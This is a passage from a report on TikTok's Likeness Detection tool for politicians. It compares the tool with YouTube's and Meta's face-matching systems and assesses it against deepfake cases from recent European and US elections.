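The Irish case did not concern Likeness Detection, which did not exist when the inquiry began. TikTok has not said where it stores enrolled people's face templates or whether staff in China can access them. Project Clover's use of pseudonyms would be a weak safeguard for these templates. Replacing a name with a code makes a viewing history harder to trace, but anyone with suitable software and a press photograph could still identify the person from the template.

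On the other hand, a foreign intelligence service doesn't need TikTok to get a well-known politician's face template, because it can compute one from her campaign poster. The template is therefore probably among the less valuable things she would hand over, even though she can't change her face after a leak as she could a password.

Other data may be more revealing. If TikTok logs dashboard activity, those records could show which fakes worried her campaign, how quickly her staff noticed them and which they chose to ignore. The app also collects information from the phone it runs on. The European Parliament banned TikTok from staff devices in 2023 over such security concerns, long before the likeness tool was available there.

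Enrolling adds fairly little to the data TikTok already has about a candidate who campaigns on the platform every day. A defence minister who has stayed off it would give up much more, and might reasonably prefer to have an aide search for fakes on a separate phone.

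## How do YouTube's and Meta's tools compare?

YouTube started offering likeness detection about a year before TikTok's London announcement, and its help pages include answers to several questions that TikTok has left open. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses face recognition more narrowly, to find scam adverts that show a public figure's face.

### How YouTube's tool grew

YouTube announced the project in December 2024 with Creative Artists Agency (CAA), which represents actors and athletes. In April 2025 it named six creator channels as testers, including those of MrBeast and Marques Brownlee (Rijo, *Likeness detection*, 2026). That September, it promised the tool to everyone in the YouTube Partner Program, which lets creators earn money from their videos. Amjad Hanif, YouTube's vice president of creator products, said creators could already ask YouTube to remove AI fakes and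 that the new technology would "scale that protection" (Axios, *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators*, 2025). The tool therefore helped people find fakes faster without changing the rules for removing them.

The beta reached its first creators on 21 October 2025. MacRumors (2025) reported that YouTube started with those it thought most likely to need the tool and promised access to all monetised creators by January 2026. About 4 million creators in the programme were eligible, according to MediaPost's *YouTube Rolls Out Likeness Detection To All Creators Over 18*.

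On 10 March 2026, YouTube expanded its deepfake detection tool to a pilot group of government officials, political candidates and journalists. It would not say who was in the group, even when reporters asked about President Trump, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). YouTube extended the tool to celebrities in April. Biometric Update's *YouTube offers its biometric deepfake detection tool to celebrities* reported that YouTube had worked with CAA and three other talent and management companies on that expansion.

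On 16 May, YouTube began opening the tool to all creators aged 18 or over, which it expected to take a few weeks. Engadget's *YouTube's AI deepfake detection tool is now available to all creators* reports that YouTube spokesperson Jack Malon told The Verge anybody could use it. Users still need to own or manage a channel, and the tool isn't yet available in some countries. But a first-time council candidate with forty subscribers can enrol on YouTube and might not count as an "eligible creator" on TikTok.

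YouTube has also published a procedure for teams. Each person who appears on a channel enrols separately, and the channel's managers and editors can then review matches and request removals for all of them. YouTube shows the enrolled person's name beside each match when several people share a channel. A political party could enrol its leading figures this way, but it would have to make each of them a manager of its channel. TikTok has not published a comparable procedure.

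### Content ID and where the resemblance ends

YouTube compares likeness detection to Content ID, its system for finding copyrighted music and video. Rene Ritchie, YouTube's creator liaison, said the two had the "same foundation", according to Gutelle's *YouTube enters next phase of deepfake crackdown with likeness detection*.

With Content ID, a record company gives YouTube a copy of a song. Software turns the recording into a fingerprint, a compact description of its sound, and compares new uploads with it. If part of an upload matches, YouTube blocks the video, runs adverts and pays the company, or leaves the video up and tracks its views. The company chooses among these options in advance, so nobody there has to watch the video.

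Likeness detection also compares new uploads with a stored reference, but a match only adds the video to a review list. The enrolled person can then request removal under YouTube's privacy rules, file a copyright request if the video reuses their own footage, or archive the match and leave the video online. Staff decide on privacy requests. YouTube requires the likeness to be realistic and weighs factors such as satire and whether the video shows a public figure endorsing a candidate. It also gives some uploaders time to edit or delete the video before it reviews the complaint, which is fair to the uploader, but the delay hurts a candidate two days before a vote.

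The extra step is necessary because a face match shows much less than a copyright match. A record company usually has at least a plausible claim to an upload that contains three minutes of its song, but a video that contains a minister's face might be a deepfake, a news report, a joke or her own campaign advert.

Since August 2026, YouTube has displayed complaints about AI likenesses alongside copyright claims in a single menu. A "likeness claim" can block a video completely, although the person shown or a representative still has to file it. The uploader can dispute the claim on four grounds, which Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, lists:

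- The person gave explicit consent.
- The video is parody or satire, or is in the public interest.
- Nobody used AI to make or alter it.
- The person doesn't appear in it.

These grounds cover most of the mistakes the Greek politician's staff could make with their own list of matches, such as filing against the video her party approved, the talking statue, a genuine interview or the colleague who resembles her. TikTok doesn't appear to have published a comparable list of grounds for its tool.

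A satirist whose video is blocked still has to dispute the claim while the video is offline. Rijo noted that YouTube did not disclose how long disputes take, whether a person reviews every case or how many disputes succeed. According to Social Media Today, likeness claims don't add strikes to a channel's record, which limits the damage from a malicious claim.

Content ID also lets copyright owners earn money from other people's uploads. Diab (2026), in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, credits it with turning one of the music industry's biggest worries into a source of income. YouTube has considered something similar for likenesses. Earning advertising revenue this way might suit a singer whose fans make AI duets, but probably not a minister whom a deepfake shows confessing to bribery.

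### Faces first, voices later

YouTube scans each new video once and doesn't search older uploads. The scan doesn't seem to be limited to videos already identified as AI-made, since YouTube's help page describes a search for enrolled faces in new uploads and warns that genuine clips may appear in the results. If that reading is right, YouTube's approach is nearly the opposite of the one suggested by TikTok's American test. It makes deepfakes without an AI label more likely to reach the review list, but also reposted television interviews. YouTube won't remove genuine footage under its privacy rules, so the person shown can only try a copyright request, if she owns the footage.

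YouTube also has more reference material than TikTok, which may have only a single selfie. YouTube uses the selfie video from the identity check and images of the person's face from videos on the platform, so a politician who posts regularly gives the software more to work from.

YouTube has taken longer to cover voices than faces. At its annual creator event in September 2026, it said it would add speaking voices later in the year to make matches more accurate, according to Stout in *Made on YouTube 2026*. That wording suggests voice may serve as extra evidence for a face match, in which case the tool would still miss a cloned voice over pictures of a parliament building. On 4 December, YouTube began releasing a separate tool that finds AI imitations of singing voices. According to Flynn (2026) in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*, only artists and their representatives can use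 it, and they can't yet earn money from the matches. YouTube doesn't appear to have released the speaking-voice feature yet, so a politician who finds a cloned speech has to report it by hand.

### What YouTube's longer record shows

YouTube doesn't appear to have published how many people have enrolled in its tool, how many matches the tool has found, how many removals people have requested or how many YouTube has granted. After a year of use, those numbers should be the best available evidence on whether these tools work. The 4 million figure counts creators who were eligible before the tool opened to all adults.

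The closest thing to a result is a comment Hanif made in March 2026. According to Axios, he said creators had asked YouTube to remove relatively few of the videos they found, because most were "fairly benign or additive to their overall business".

Hanif's explanation is plausible for creators. A fan's AI clip of a YouTube star can bring the star new viewers, and a technology reviewer may not mind appearing as a cartoon astronaut. The explanation also fits the tool's design, since much of what the tool lists could not be removed anyway. In a hypothetical case, a creator gets 200 matches, of which 180 are genuine clips, 15 are harmless AI jokes and 5 are scams. If she reports only the scams, she requests removal of 2.5% of the matches, even though she has reported every harmful fake.

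The number of requests could also be low because the tool misses some fakes, which creators can report only if they find them some other way. Some creators may also have stopped checking their lists or decided that requests were a waste of time. In January 2026, scammers were using a financial creator's likeness in deepfakes on YouTube, and the company was slow to remove them, according to PPC Land. This is one case, but it shows that some of the fakes were harmful.

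Hanif was also describing creators' experience, and he spoke on the day YouTube announced the pilot for politicians, so his remark is almost no evidence about elections. A candidate gains little from a realistic video of herself saying something she never said, even if it is flattering. Politicians could request removals much more often than creators do, and YouTube could easily show whether they do by publishing separate figures for the pilot group.

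France Télévisions, the French public broadcaster, agreed in April 2026 to use the tool to protect its presenters, a sign of demand in Europe. A broadcaster has staff to check the matches and owns much of the footage that forgers would alter, so it can use YouTube's copyright route more easily than most politicians can.

### Could Google train AI on the enrolment data?

Critics found a gap between YouTube's promises and Google's privacy policy, and YouTube's own statements also differ slightly. When it extended the tool to politicians, YouTube wrote that setup data "is not used to train Google's generative AI models". On its help page, YouTube adds "without your consent".

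The two statements are compatible if Google has never asked for that consent. But the longer version allows Google to ask later, and a politician who read only the March announcement might think Google had ruled this out. Enrolled people can already tick an optional box that lets YouTube use their face and voice templates to improve likeness detection, and they can untick it later and keep using the tool. The box covers only training the detector to recognise them, which is very different from training a video generator to imitate them. The available evidence doesn't show that Google has used enrolment data to train a generator.

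YouTube is much more specific than TikTok about how long it keeps data. It keeps a user's selfie video, legal name and face template for up to three years after they last signed in to YouTube, and deletes them if the user turns the tool off. Information from the user's identity document stays in their Google payments profile until they delete it, whereas TikTok says it doesn't keep the document.

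YouTube says its legal basis for scanning faces is consent for people who enrolled and "legitimate interests" for everyone else, including children. It also says it immediately discards the faces of people who never enrolled. Legitimate interests can justify ordinary data processing under the GDPR, but they are not among the Article 9 exceptions for biometric data. YouTube's position therefore seems to depend on Article 9 not covering those faces, and TikTok's best argument depends on the same doubtful point.

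### Meta's search for scam adverts

Fortune (2024) reported that Meta began testing face recognition against "celeb-bait" adverts in October 2024, three years after it shut down an earlier face recognition system. In these adverts, scammers use a famous person's image to attract victims, for example to a fake investment scheme.

When Meta suspects that an advert is a scam showing a public figure, its software compares the face in the advert with participating public figures' Facebook and Instagram profile pictures, according to Meta's *Testing new ways to combat scams*. If the faces match and Meta confirms the scam, it blocks the advert without the public figure having to review or report anything.

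Meta extended the feature to Britain, the European Union and South Korea in March 2025, according to The Star's *Meta targets fake celebrity ads in Europe, South Korea* (2025). Public figures there have to turn it on. Meta seems to have published no results beyond saying, without giving numbers, that early tests showed "promising results" in the speed and effectiveness of detection, as quoted in PetaPixel's *Meta Tests Facial Recognition Tech to Fight Deepfake Celebrity Ads* (2024).

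Meta's task is easier than TikTok's in some respects. Its tool searches a small pool of suspicious adverts, which leaves fewer chances for a false match. It also doesn't need to establish whether anyone used AI, because an advert can be a scam even if the photograph in it is real. But because the tool looks only at adverts, it would probably do nothing about a fake withdrawal speech posted as an ordinary video.

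### Did Meta launch a likeness tool in 2026?

Meta doesn't appear to have launched a tool in 2026 that searches ordinary posts for an enrolled person's face. Its nearest equivalent is content protection, which looks for copies of a creator's videos. *Meta expands content protection to Instagram* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta introduced the tool on Facebook in 2025 and extended it to eligible Instagram creators on 17 November 2026, two days before TikTok's forum.

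Creators can do more with a match in Meta's tool than on TikTok or YouTube. They can block the copy themselves, add a label that links to the original, track the copy's performance or let it stay up. Technopolis News' *Instagram extends its anti-repost tool to AI-altered videos* (2026) reports that Meta also plans to find AI-generated videos that keep a creator's original sound but replace the pictures, starting with a small group.

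Content protection could help a politician if a forger altered one of her own Instagram videos and left enough of the picture or sound intact. An entirely AI-generated scene would contain nothing to match. Ammon News' *Facebook makes it easier for creators to report impersonators* identified the same gap in the Facebook version, which matched duplicate content but didn't detect unauthorised use of a person's likeness.

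Meta's own AI products have sometimes added to the problem. In July 2026, Meta withdrew a feature that let people generate AI images of anyone with a public Instagram account by mentioning the account (Moon, 2026, *Meta deactivates feature that let you generate AI images*). On 2 December, Meta said it would limit the reach of realistic AI content that creators had failed to label and stop recommending repeat offenders to new users. Harrison Dupré (2026) questioned whether Meta would enforce this effectively, in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*. The policy could slow a deepfake's spread without the victim's involvement, but only if Meta recognises the video as AI-made.

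### The three tools side by side

The table describes the tools as of early December 2026. Meta's column covers only its search for scam adverts, because content protection doesn't search for faces.

| | TikTok | YouTube | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | "Eligible" creators and political or government accounts; exact conditions unpublished | Adults who own or manage a channel, except in some countries | Public figures, who must opt in in the EU and Britain |
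| Identity check | An outside company; identity document and live selfie in the US test | Government identity document and selfie video | No separate check described; uses profile pictures |
| Face or voice | Face; voice unconfirmed | Face; singing voices for artists; speaking voices promised | Face |
| What the company scans | Apparently only AI-generated content; unclear whether this includes older videos | Each new upload, once | Adverts it already suspects are scams |
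| Who decides on removal | TikTok, after a report | YouTube, after a request; uploaders can dispute likeness claims | Meta, without needing a report |
| Published results | None | "Relatively few" removal requests from creators; no counts | "Promising" early tests; no counts |

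## What have deepfakes done in recent elections?

None of the candidates in the European elections below could have used Likeness Detection, because TikTok had not yet released it. But the fakes they faced show what such a tool would have to handle. It could have helped with a fake only if four conditions were met: the fake imitated a real person, that person was eligible and enrolled, the fake was on TikTok, and TikTok recognised it as AI-made. A video that fails any of these conditions usually won't appear on the dashboard.

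### Slovakia, 2023: a fake recording

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, an audio recording of a fabricated conversation began to spread online. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to be talking to Monika Tódová, a well-known investigative journalist. According to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election*, the two voices discussed buying Roma votes, manipulating the count and bribing journalists.

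The recording spread through social networks and chain emails, and tens of thousands of people heard it, according to *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023). *Synthetic Influence* (Demény, Krekó and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Budapest institute Political Capital, mentions thousands of shares on platforms including Facebook and TikTok.

Šimečka and Tódová's newspaper immediately denied that the recording was real, and AFP's fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. But Slovak rules require the media and politicians to stay silent for the last 48 hours before a vote, which made the recording hard to debunk widely. At the time, Meta's policy on manipulated media covered only video, according to Vumetric's *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia* (2023). No platform appears to have published how quickly it removed the recording, if it did.

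Šimečka's party, Progressive Slovakia, lost to Robert Fico's Smer by 18% to 22.9%. Demény and colleagues take that gap as evidence that the recording had an impact, because the last polls had shown Smer ahead by only 0.5 or 1.5 points. This evidence is weak. In a poll of 1,000 people, the lead between two parties on about 20% each has a margin of error of roughly four points, so sampling error alone could explain most of the difference between the polls and the result. Exit polls taken after the recording had spread also showed Progressive Slovakia several points ahead, which suggests that pollsters were having trouble measuring Smer's support in general.

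Tomáš Valášek, the party's vice-president, doubted that the recording had lost it votes. In a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he said the party's own analysis showed it doing better among undecided voters in the final days. He had an interest in defending the campaign, but his account fits the exit polls. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the recording helped mobilise Fico's voters, but calls its analysis speculative. *Beyond the deepfake hype*, a reassessment in Harvard's misinformation journal, emphasises other factors, including politicians' own role in amplifying misinformation.

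The recording reached TikTok, and Šimečka, as a party leader, would presumably have qualified for Likeness Detection. But the tool would probably have missed it, because a sound recording has no face to match.

### Ireland, 2025: a candidate "withdraws"

On 21 October 2025, three days before Ireland's presidential election, accounts called "RTÉ News AI" published a fake bulletin imitating the national broadcaster. An AI version of the presenter Sharon Ní Bheoláin announced that Catherine Connolly, the leading candidate, had withdrawn. An AI version of Connolly then confirmed it to a dismayed crowd, and a fake political correspondent said the election was cancelled and her rival Heather Humphreys would take office.

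The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) reported that the video drew almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares on Facebook in almost 12 hours. It also drew tens of thousands of views on X, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'*. The video was one of several fakes, including another bulletin announcing that 56% of early ballots were spoilt, according to RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election*. The Irish Post reported that the fake videos together drew nearly 200,000 views on Facebook.

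The main delay came after the video was found. Art O'Leary, who heads Ireland's Electoral Commission, told a parliamentary committee that his staff spotted it at 10.30pm, within minutes of its appearance, and contacted Meta before midnight. Meta had suspended the account by the time people got up, he said in the Irish Examiner's *Stopping deepfake videos from going viral is like 'whack-a-mole'*. His account is hard to reconcile exactly with the 12 hours reported in the press, but in either version Meta knew about the video for most of the time it was online. An alert to Connolly's phone could have saved only minutes of the hours Meta took to decide.

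YouTube had put an AI label on its copy, but the channel was still active on the Wednesday morning. Some of the channel's other fake bulletins had been online for over a month, with only hundreds of views each.

Connolly won with 63% of first-preference votes. Demény and colleagues link the video to a fall in her poll rating from 44% to 40%, but the headline on the final poll they cite was that she had extended her lead. Anyone who believed the video also had three days to learn that she was still a candidate. The same video could have done more harm on the morning of a close vote.

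TikTok's tool is much better suited to a less famous fake. *Irish Presidential Election 2025* (2025), by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, describes a TikTok video in which an AI-generated Connolly says she is a Freemason and loves "money, the banks and Hamas". The video had over 4,500 views and no AI label, and it was still online a week after the vote. Because it showed a real candidate's face on TikTok, the tool could have alerted her campaign, which may never have seen the video.

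But TikTok had not labelled the video, so a search limited to recognised AI content might have missed it. The researchers collected 43 AI-made election posts across platforms and found AI labels on only about six of them (14%). TikTok has labelled far more content since then, so such a search would be more likely to find the video now.

### What TikTok did with expert reports in Ireland

The Irish election also provides the best available evidence of what happens once TikTok knows about a political deepfake. *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?* (O'Brien and Culloty, 2026) describes how the Irish branch of the European Digital Media Observatory, a network of researchers and fact-checkers, reported election content through a special channel. An analyst trained in digital forensics checked each AI item before it was reported.

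The group sent TikTok ten AI-generated items. TikTok removed five and did nothing about the other five. For example, it removed several videos from an account that posted AI images of Irish politicians but left up three others. O'Brien and Culloty reproduce one that showed a politician in handcuffs. They complain that platform representatives often knew little about the election and could not explain their decisions.

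TikTok answered the group's reports in six hours on average, faster than any other platform in the scheme. That average covers all 50 items sent to TikTok, most of which weren't AI-made.

Ten items are far too few to give a reliable removal rate, and TikTok may have had good reasons for leaving some of them up. Still, a politician's report through the dashboard would contain less evidence than these reports did. If TikTok handles such reports no better, a candidate who reports ten deepfakes of herself might get five removed. The researchers saw no sign that any of the platforms had scanned for AI content and labelled it before anyone complained.

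### Poland, 2025: young women who didn't exist

In late 2025, a TikTok profile became popular in Poland with videos of AI-generated young women in national colours calling for the country to leave the European Union. Some of the videos attacked Prime Minister Donald Tusk's government, according to Notes from Poland, which credited the analysis group Res Futura with drawing attention to the account. The campaign targeted young Poles on one of the country's most divisive questions, though no national election was under way.

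Poland's government said there was no doubt this was Russian disinformation and asked the European Commission to investigate TikTok. Reuters reported that the profile had disappeared by 30 December, but it is unclear whether TikTok or the owner removed it. heise online's *AI disinformation on TikTok* described the videos' reach as high without giving a number. Nobody seems to have measured their effect on opinion.

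Likeness Detection could not have helped here, because the women resembled no one in particular and so there was nobody to enrol. TikTok would have had to act on the AI content itself or on the account's behaviour.

### Hungary, 2026: AI video as a campaign style

The campaign before Hungary's election on 12 April 2026 had far more AI video than the other cases, and much of it came from known political actors. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its allies used AI video against Péter Magyar, the leader of the opposition party Tisza.

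Most of the videos with a known source ran on Facebook. Demény and colleagues recorded these among others:

| Video | Published by | Facebook views |
|---|---|---|
| Magyar announces pension cuts, in words that other people had spoken | Balázs Orbán, the prime minister's political director | 500,000 |
| Magyar appears to smash a cardboard Orbán on stage, in altered real footage | Fidesz's parliamentary group | 239,000 |
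| Magyar mutters in a straitjacket in an isolation room | NEM, a pro-government movement | 7.4 million |
| Magyar and a colleague drag a young man from his home to be a soldier | NEM | 10 million |
| A girl waits for her father, whose captors execute him in a war | Fidesz and its Budapest branch | About 1.5 million |

A cartoon-style video by NEM reached 28 million views, though Hungary has only 8.1 million registered voters. View counts can exceed the number of viewers because one person can watch a video several times and paid promotion can show it repeatedly. NEM had spent over €1.5 million on Facebook and YouTube promotion between June and October 2025, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *AI content spreads in Hungary ahead of 2026 elections*. A news page linked to the opposition Democratic Coalition party also used AI, publishing six realistic videos of invented Hungarians abroad who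 laughed about voting for Orbán.

On TikTok, the AI videos came mainly from anonymous accounts. *Influence Campaign on TikTok Uses AI Videos to Boost Hungary's Orbán* (Lee and Roache, 2026), a report for the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, identified 34 accounts with about 10 million views. TikTok banned them for belonging to a covert influence operation. Twenty-two of the accounts were created on just two days in January, about two months before TikTok confirmed its finding on 18 March.

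Bans did not stop the AI videos. Two days before the vote, the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz counted at least 63 TikTok accounts and 17 Facebook pages that had spread the government's messages in at least 3,000 AI videos. Lakmusz's *A very busy week with political ads worth 2 million forints* notes that new TikTok accounts kept appearing as TikTok deleted old ones, while the Facebook pages carried on almost undisturbed.

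Few of the TikTok videos that Lee and Roache describe would have triggered an alert for Magyar, because many showed talking animals, toddlers or invented people. Six fake news reports, with 385,000 views in total, combined an AI-generated presenter with real clips of Magyar looking irritated. The tool might have listed these because his face was in them, but only if TikTok had recognised the unlabelled reports as AI-made. A match would have been useful to him even though the footage of him was genuine.

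The clearest matches for the tool would have been 13 videos from one account, in which AI versions of Johnny Depp, Leonardo DiCaprio and the boxer Jake Paul disparaged Magyar. The videos carried an AI label and showed real people's faces, so the tool could probably have found them if the three men had enrolled. But the alerts would have gone to the three men rather than to Magyar's campaign, and their publicists might not understand Hungarian or care much about a video with 13,000 views.

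In a phone survey of 1,000 Hungarian adults in late March, 73% said they had seen political videos on social media that they thought were AI-made. Of those, 52% had sometimes been unsure whether a video was real. Demény and colleagues also report that 37% had believed a video and later learned that it was fake, which leaves out anyone who never found out. Tisza supporters were much more likely than Fidesz supporters to say they had seen videos they thought were AI-made (88% to 53%). The gap could reflect a difference in recognising AI as much as a difference in what people saw.

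Fidesz lost the election. Krekó, Demény and colleagues conclude in *Hungary’s 2026 Election* that the AI campaign was only partly successful. They note that 90% of those surveyed found such tools entirely unacceptable in politics, and they also point to a trusted challenger, advance warnings about manipulation, and voters' fatigue with government disinformation. These explanations are plausible, but the defeat doesn't show that the videos had no effect, because Fidesz might have done even worse without them.

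### Romania, 2024: real videos, artificial popularity

In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election after Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, unexpectedly won the first round. The main concern about TikTok was that coordinated accounts and undisclosed paid promotion had made him look more popular than he was. The European Commission later opened proceedings against TikTok. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* describes the vote as one of three recent tests of EU platform law and calls the results sobering.

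Romania is the most serious election case so far to involve TikTok, but deepfakes were not central to it. Georgescu really appeared in his campaign videos and wanted people to see them, so a face search would have found nothing for him to report. His opponents could not have enrolled his face.

### Which cases the tool could have helped with

The table applies the four questions to each case as if the tool had been available. "Eligible" is a judgement based on press reports about TikTok's rules, and nobody can know who would have enrolled.

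| Case | Imitated a real person? | Eligible to enrol? | On TikTok? | Recognisable as AI-made? | Could the tool have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovak recording | Yes, by voice | Šimečka probably; Tódová unclear | Yes | Uncertain | Probably not |
| Irish withdrawal video | Yes | Connolly probably | Apparently not; Facebook, YouTube and X | YouTube labelled it, Facebook did not | Only with copies on TikTok |
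| Irish "Freemason" video | Yes | Connolly probably | Yes | TikTok had not labelled it | Yes, if TikTok recognised it |
| Polish "Polexit" videos | No | Nobody to enrol | Yes | Uncertain | No |
| Hungarian party videos of Magyar | Yes | Magyar probably | Mainly on Facebook | Some openly AI-made | Only with copies on TikTok |
| Hungarian TikTok network | Sometimes, mostly foreign celebrities | Celebrities possibly | Yes | Some videos labelled | A little |
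| Romanian promotion campaign | No, the candidate was real | Not relevant | Yes | Not relevant | No |

Of these cases, only the "Freemason" video is a good fit for TikTok's tool, and it had the smallest known audience. The fakes that reached millions either ran on other platforms or showed people who didn't exist.

This count somewhat understates the tool's usefulness, because journalists and officials noticed these cases and the tool is most useful for videos that nobody has noticed. A local candidate might face a dozen fakes with 4,500 views each, and none would appear in a study of European elections.

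The cases are a better argument against treating the tool as TikTok's main defence in an election. Anyone who wants to spread a political message with AI can avoid the tool by inventing a speaker, as the people behind the Polish and Hungarian accounts did.

### The US midterms of November 2026

American campaigns have made AI video a normal part of political advertising. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts in the 2026 midterms, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the adverts. The multiple is so large partly because campaigns spent so little in 2024, only about $60,000 based on these figures.

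The total had risen quickly. In early October, Franz and Ridout (2026) had counted less than half as much in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*. Ten days later, Greenwood (2026) reported in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 adverts made at least partly with AI.

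*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of the AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. At that rate, more than 150 of 220 adverts would have had none. Franz and Ridout blame differing state laws, under which many campaigns have no duty to disclose.

These figures may include adverts that use AI only to replace stock footage, so they do not measure deepfakes. But some adverts did imitate opponents. Republican groups used AI to show their opponents beside figures such as Hillary Clinton, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). In Texas, the group Citizens for Sanity published lifelike AI adverts of the Senate candidate James Talarico. PolitiFact reported in June that they had been shown about 1.4 million times on Facebook. Texas bans political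 deepfakes only in the last 30 days before an election, so the group could publish these adverts months earlier.

Likeness Detection would add little against opponents who work this openly. Campaigns already watch their rivals' adverts, many of which appear in public advertising libraries. To stop the deepfake adverts, Talarico needed a rule against them and someone willing to enforce it.

AI adverts may also harm the campaigns that use them. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes growing evidence of this, and cites the criticism of Andrew Cuomo's AI adverts about Zohran Mamdani in New York's 2025 mayoral race. The criticism does not show that the adverts lost Cuomo votes, but it is similar to the reaction in Hungary's survey.

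### Do political deepfakes change beliefs or votes?

Researchers can't use election results to separate the effect of one video from everything else in a campaign. They can measure that effect in experiments by randomly choosing who sees the fake. The best-known experiments suggest that deepfakes can deceive people and damage a politician's image, but they don't show that deepfakes swing elections.

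For *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 people in Britain a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. Some saw short deceptive clips, and others saw a full version that revealed that it was fake. Overall, about 16% believed Obama had made the remark, a third were unsure and half were not deceived. People who were unsure reported less trust in news on social media.

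In a smaller Dutch experiment on political attitudes, Tom Dobber and colleagues showed some of their 278 participants a fake video of a Christian Democrat leader joking about the crucifixion (*Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, 2021). Viewers thought less of him than the comparison group did, but no less of his party. Only a small group of religious voters, the people such a video would target, also thought less of the party. With so few participants, that last result needs to be replicated.

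Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger found that up to half of a sample of 5,750 Americans believed fabricated videos of politicians, but that invented scandals in text or sound were just as believable. If that still holds for today's far more realistic video, a forger could do similar damage with a fake headline, which a face search would not find.

All three experiments measured reactions soon after people watched, and none measured votes. A real voter may scroll past the video, see a correction or have decided how to vote months earlier. If 30,000 different voters in Ireland had watched the withdrawal video and 16% had believed it, as in the British experiment, it would have deceived 4,800 people in an election where about 1.65 million voted.

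Deepfakes can still do harm. A few thousand votes can decide a local seat, and repeated exposure could have effects that a single viewing does not. Labels may not undo the damage. Demény and colleagues cite research in which deepfakes kept influencing people who had received a clear warning that the videos were fake.

### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes can also help a politician who has been caught on camera, because once people know that software can fake a recording, the politician can dismiss a real one as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend."

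In *The Liar's Dividend*, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. They ran five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults between 2020 and 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read the politician's denial. The denials raised support for the politician when people had only read about the scandal, but were largely ineffective when people had watched it on video.

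The result is reassuring about video, but it may be out of date because the researchers finished collecting answers in 2022, before most people had seen a convincing AI-generated scene. By 2026, half of the Hungarians who had seen AI political videos said they had been unsure whether one was real, so a denial might now work better. Demény and colleagues add that warning people about deepfakes often makes them more sceptical of all video without helping them spot fakes.

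TikTok's labels could make a false denial more convincing. If TikTok wrongly marks a genuine recording of a minister as AI-generated, she can cite the label as independent support for her denial. She could also truthfully announce that she has reported the video through an official deepfake tool, even if the video is genuine. Journalists would need to ask TikTok what it decided, and the company has not said whether it will tell them.

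## How does the tool fit TikTok's plans for Europe's 2027 elections?

Francesca Scapolo, TikTok's government relations lead for European elections, told the London forum that protecting elections was "one of the most critical responsibilities that we have at TikTok", according to CP24. She said Likeness Detection would help politicians and governments find AI content that may use their likeness without consent. AFP went further in summarizing TikTok's position, describing the tool as a key part of the company's protection against disinformation in 2027. Kitson called it a "crucial defensive measure".

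Scapolo's version is easier to defend because only a handful of creators had the tool in November, and it can't be crucial to an election unless many more people get it before the vote.

### The 2027 calendar

AFP named Italy, France and Greece, but only France has a fixed date. The French government set the first round of the presidential election for 18 April and the second for 2 May, according to Service-Public's *The dates of the 2027 presidential election are announced* (2026). Italy and Greece have legal deadlines but could vote earlier.

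The table lists the national popular votes due in the EU. The last column is a judgement, based mainly on Phelippeaux's report that TikTok would extend the tool over the "coming months". TikTok has given no dates for individual countries.

| Country | Vote | Date or deadline in 2027 | Time after the London forum | Could candidates have the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Parliament | 7 March | 3½ months | Doubtful for most |
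| Finland | Parliament | 18 April | 5 months | Perhaps party leaders |
| France | President | 18 April and 2 May | 5 months | Probably, if TikTok gives France priority |
| Greece | Parliament | By 25 July | Up to 8 months | Probably, unless the vote comes early |
| Slovakia | Parliament | By 28 September | Up to 10 months | Probably |
| Slovenia | President | By October | Up to 11 months | Probably |
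| Poland | Parliament | By 11 November | Up to 12 months | Probably |
| Italy | Parliament | By 22 December | Up to 13 months | Probably |

Germany and Latvia also choose presidents, Germany on 30 January and Latvia by May, but assemblies elect them. A deepfake could still embarrass a candidate, though assembly members could easily ask the candidate about it.

Early elections may leave politicians less time to start using the tool than the deadlines suggest. Greece must vote within 30 days of dissolving its parliament, and Italy within 70. If the Greek prime minister called an early election in February, the fictional member of parliament from the earlier examples might have a month to learn about the tool, pass the identity check and start reading alerts.

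### Spain voted too soon

Spain voted on 29 November 2026, ten days after the London forum, though older calendars list its election in 2027 because its parliament could have sat until that summer. The conservative Popular Party and the far-right Vox together won well over the 176 seats needed for a majority, according to AsiaOne's *Conservative and far-right parties win Spain's national election, defeating Sanchez* (2026).

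TikTok presented the tool after Spain's two-week official campaign had begun, so even a party that applied that day would have had little time to use it. Likeness Detection almost certainly played no part in the election, so the election result does not show how well the tool works.

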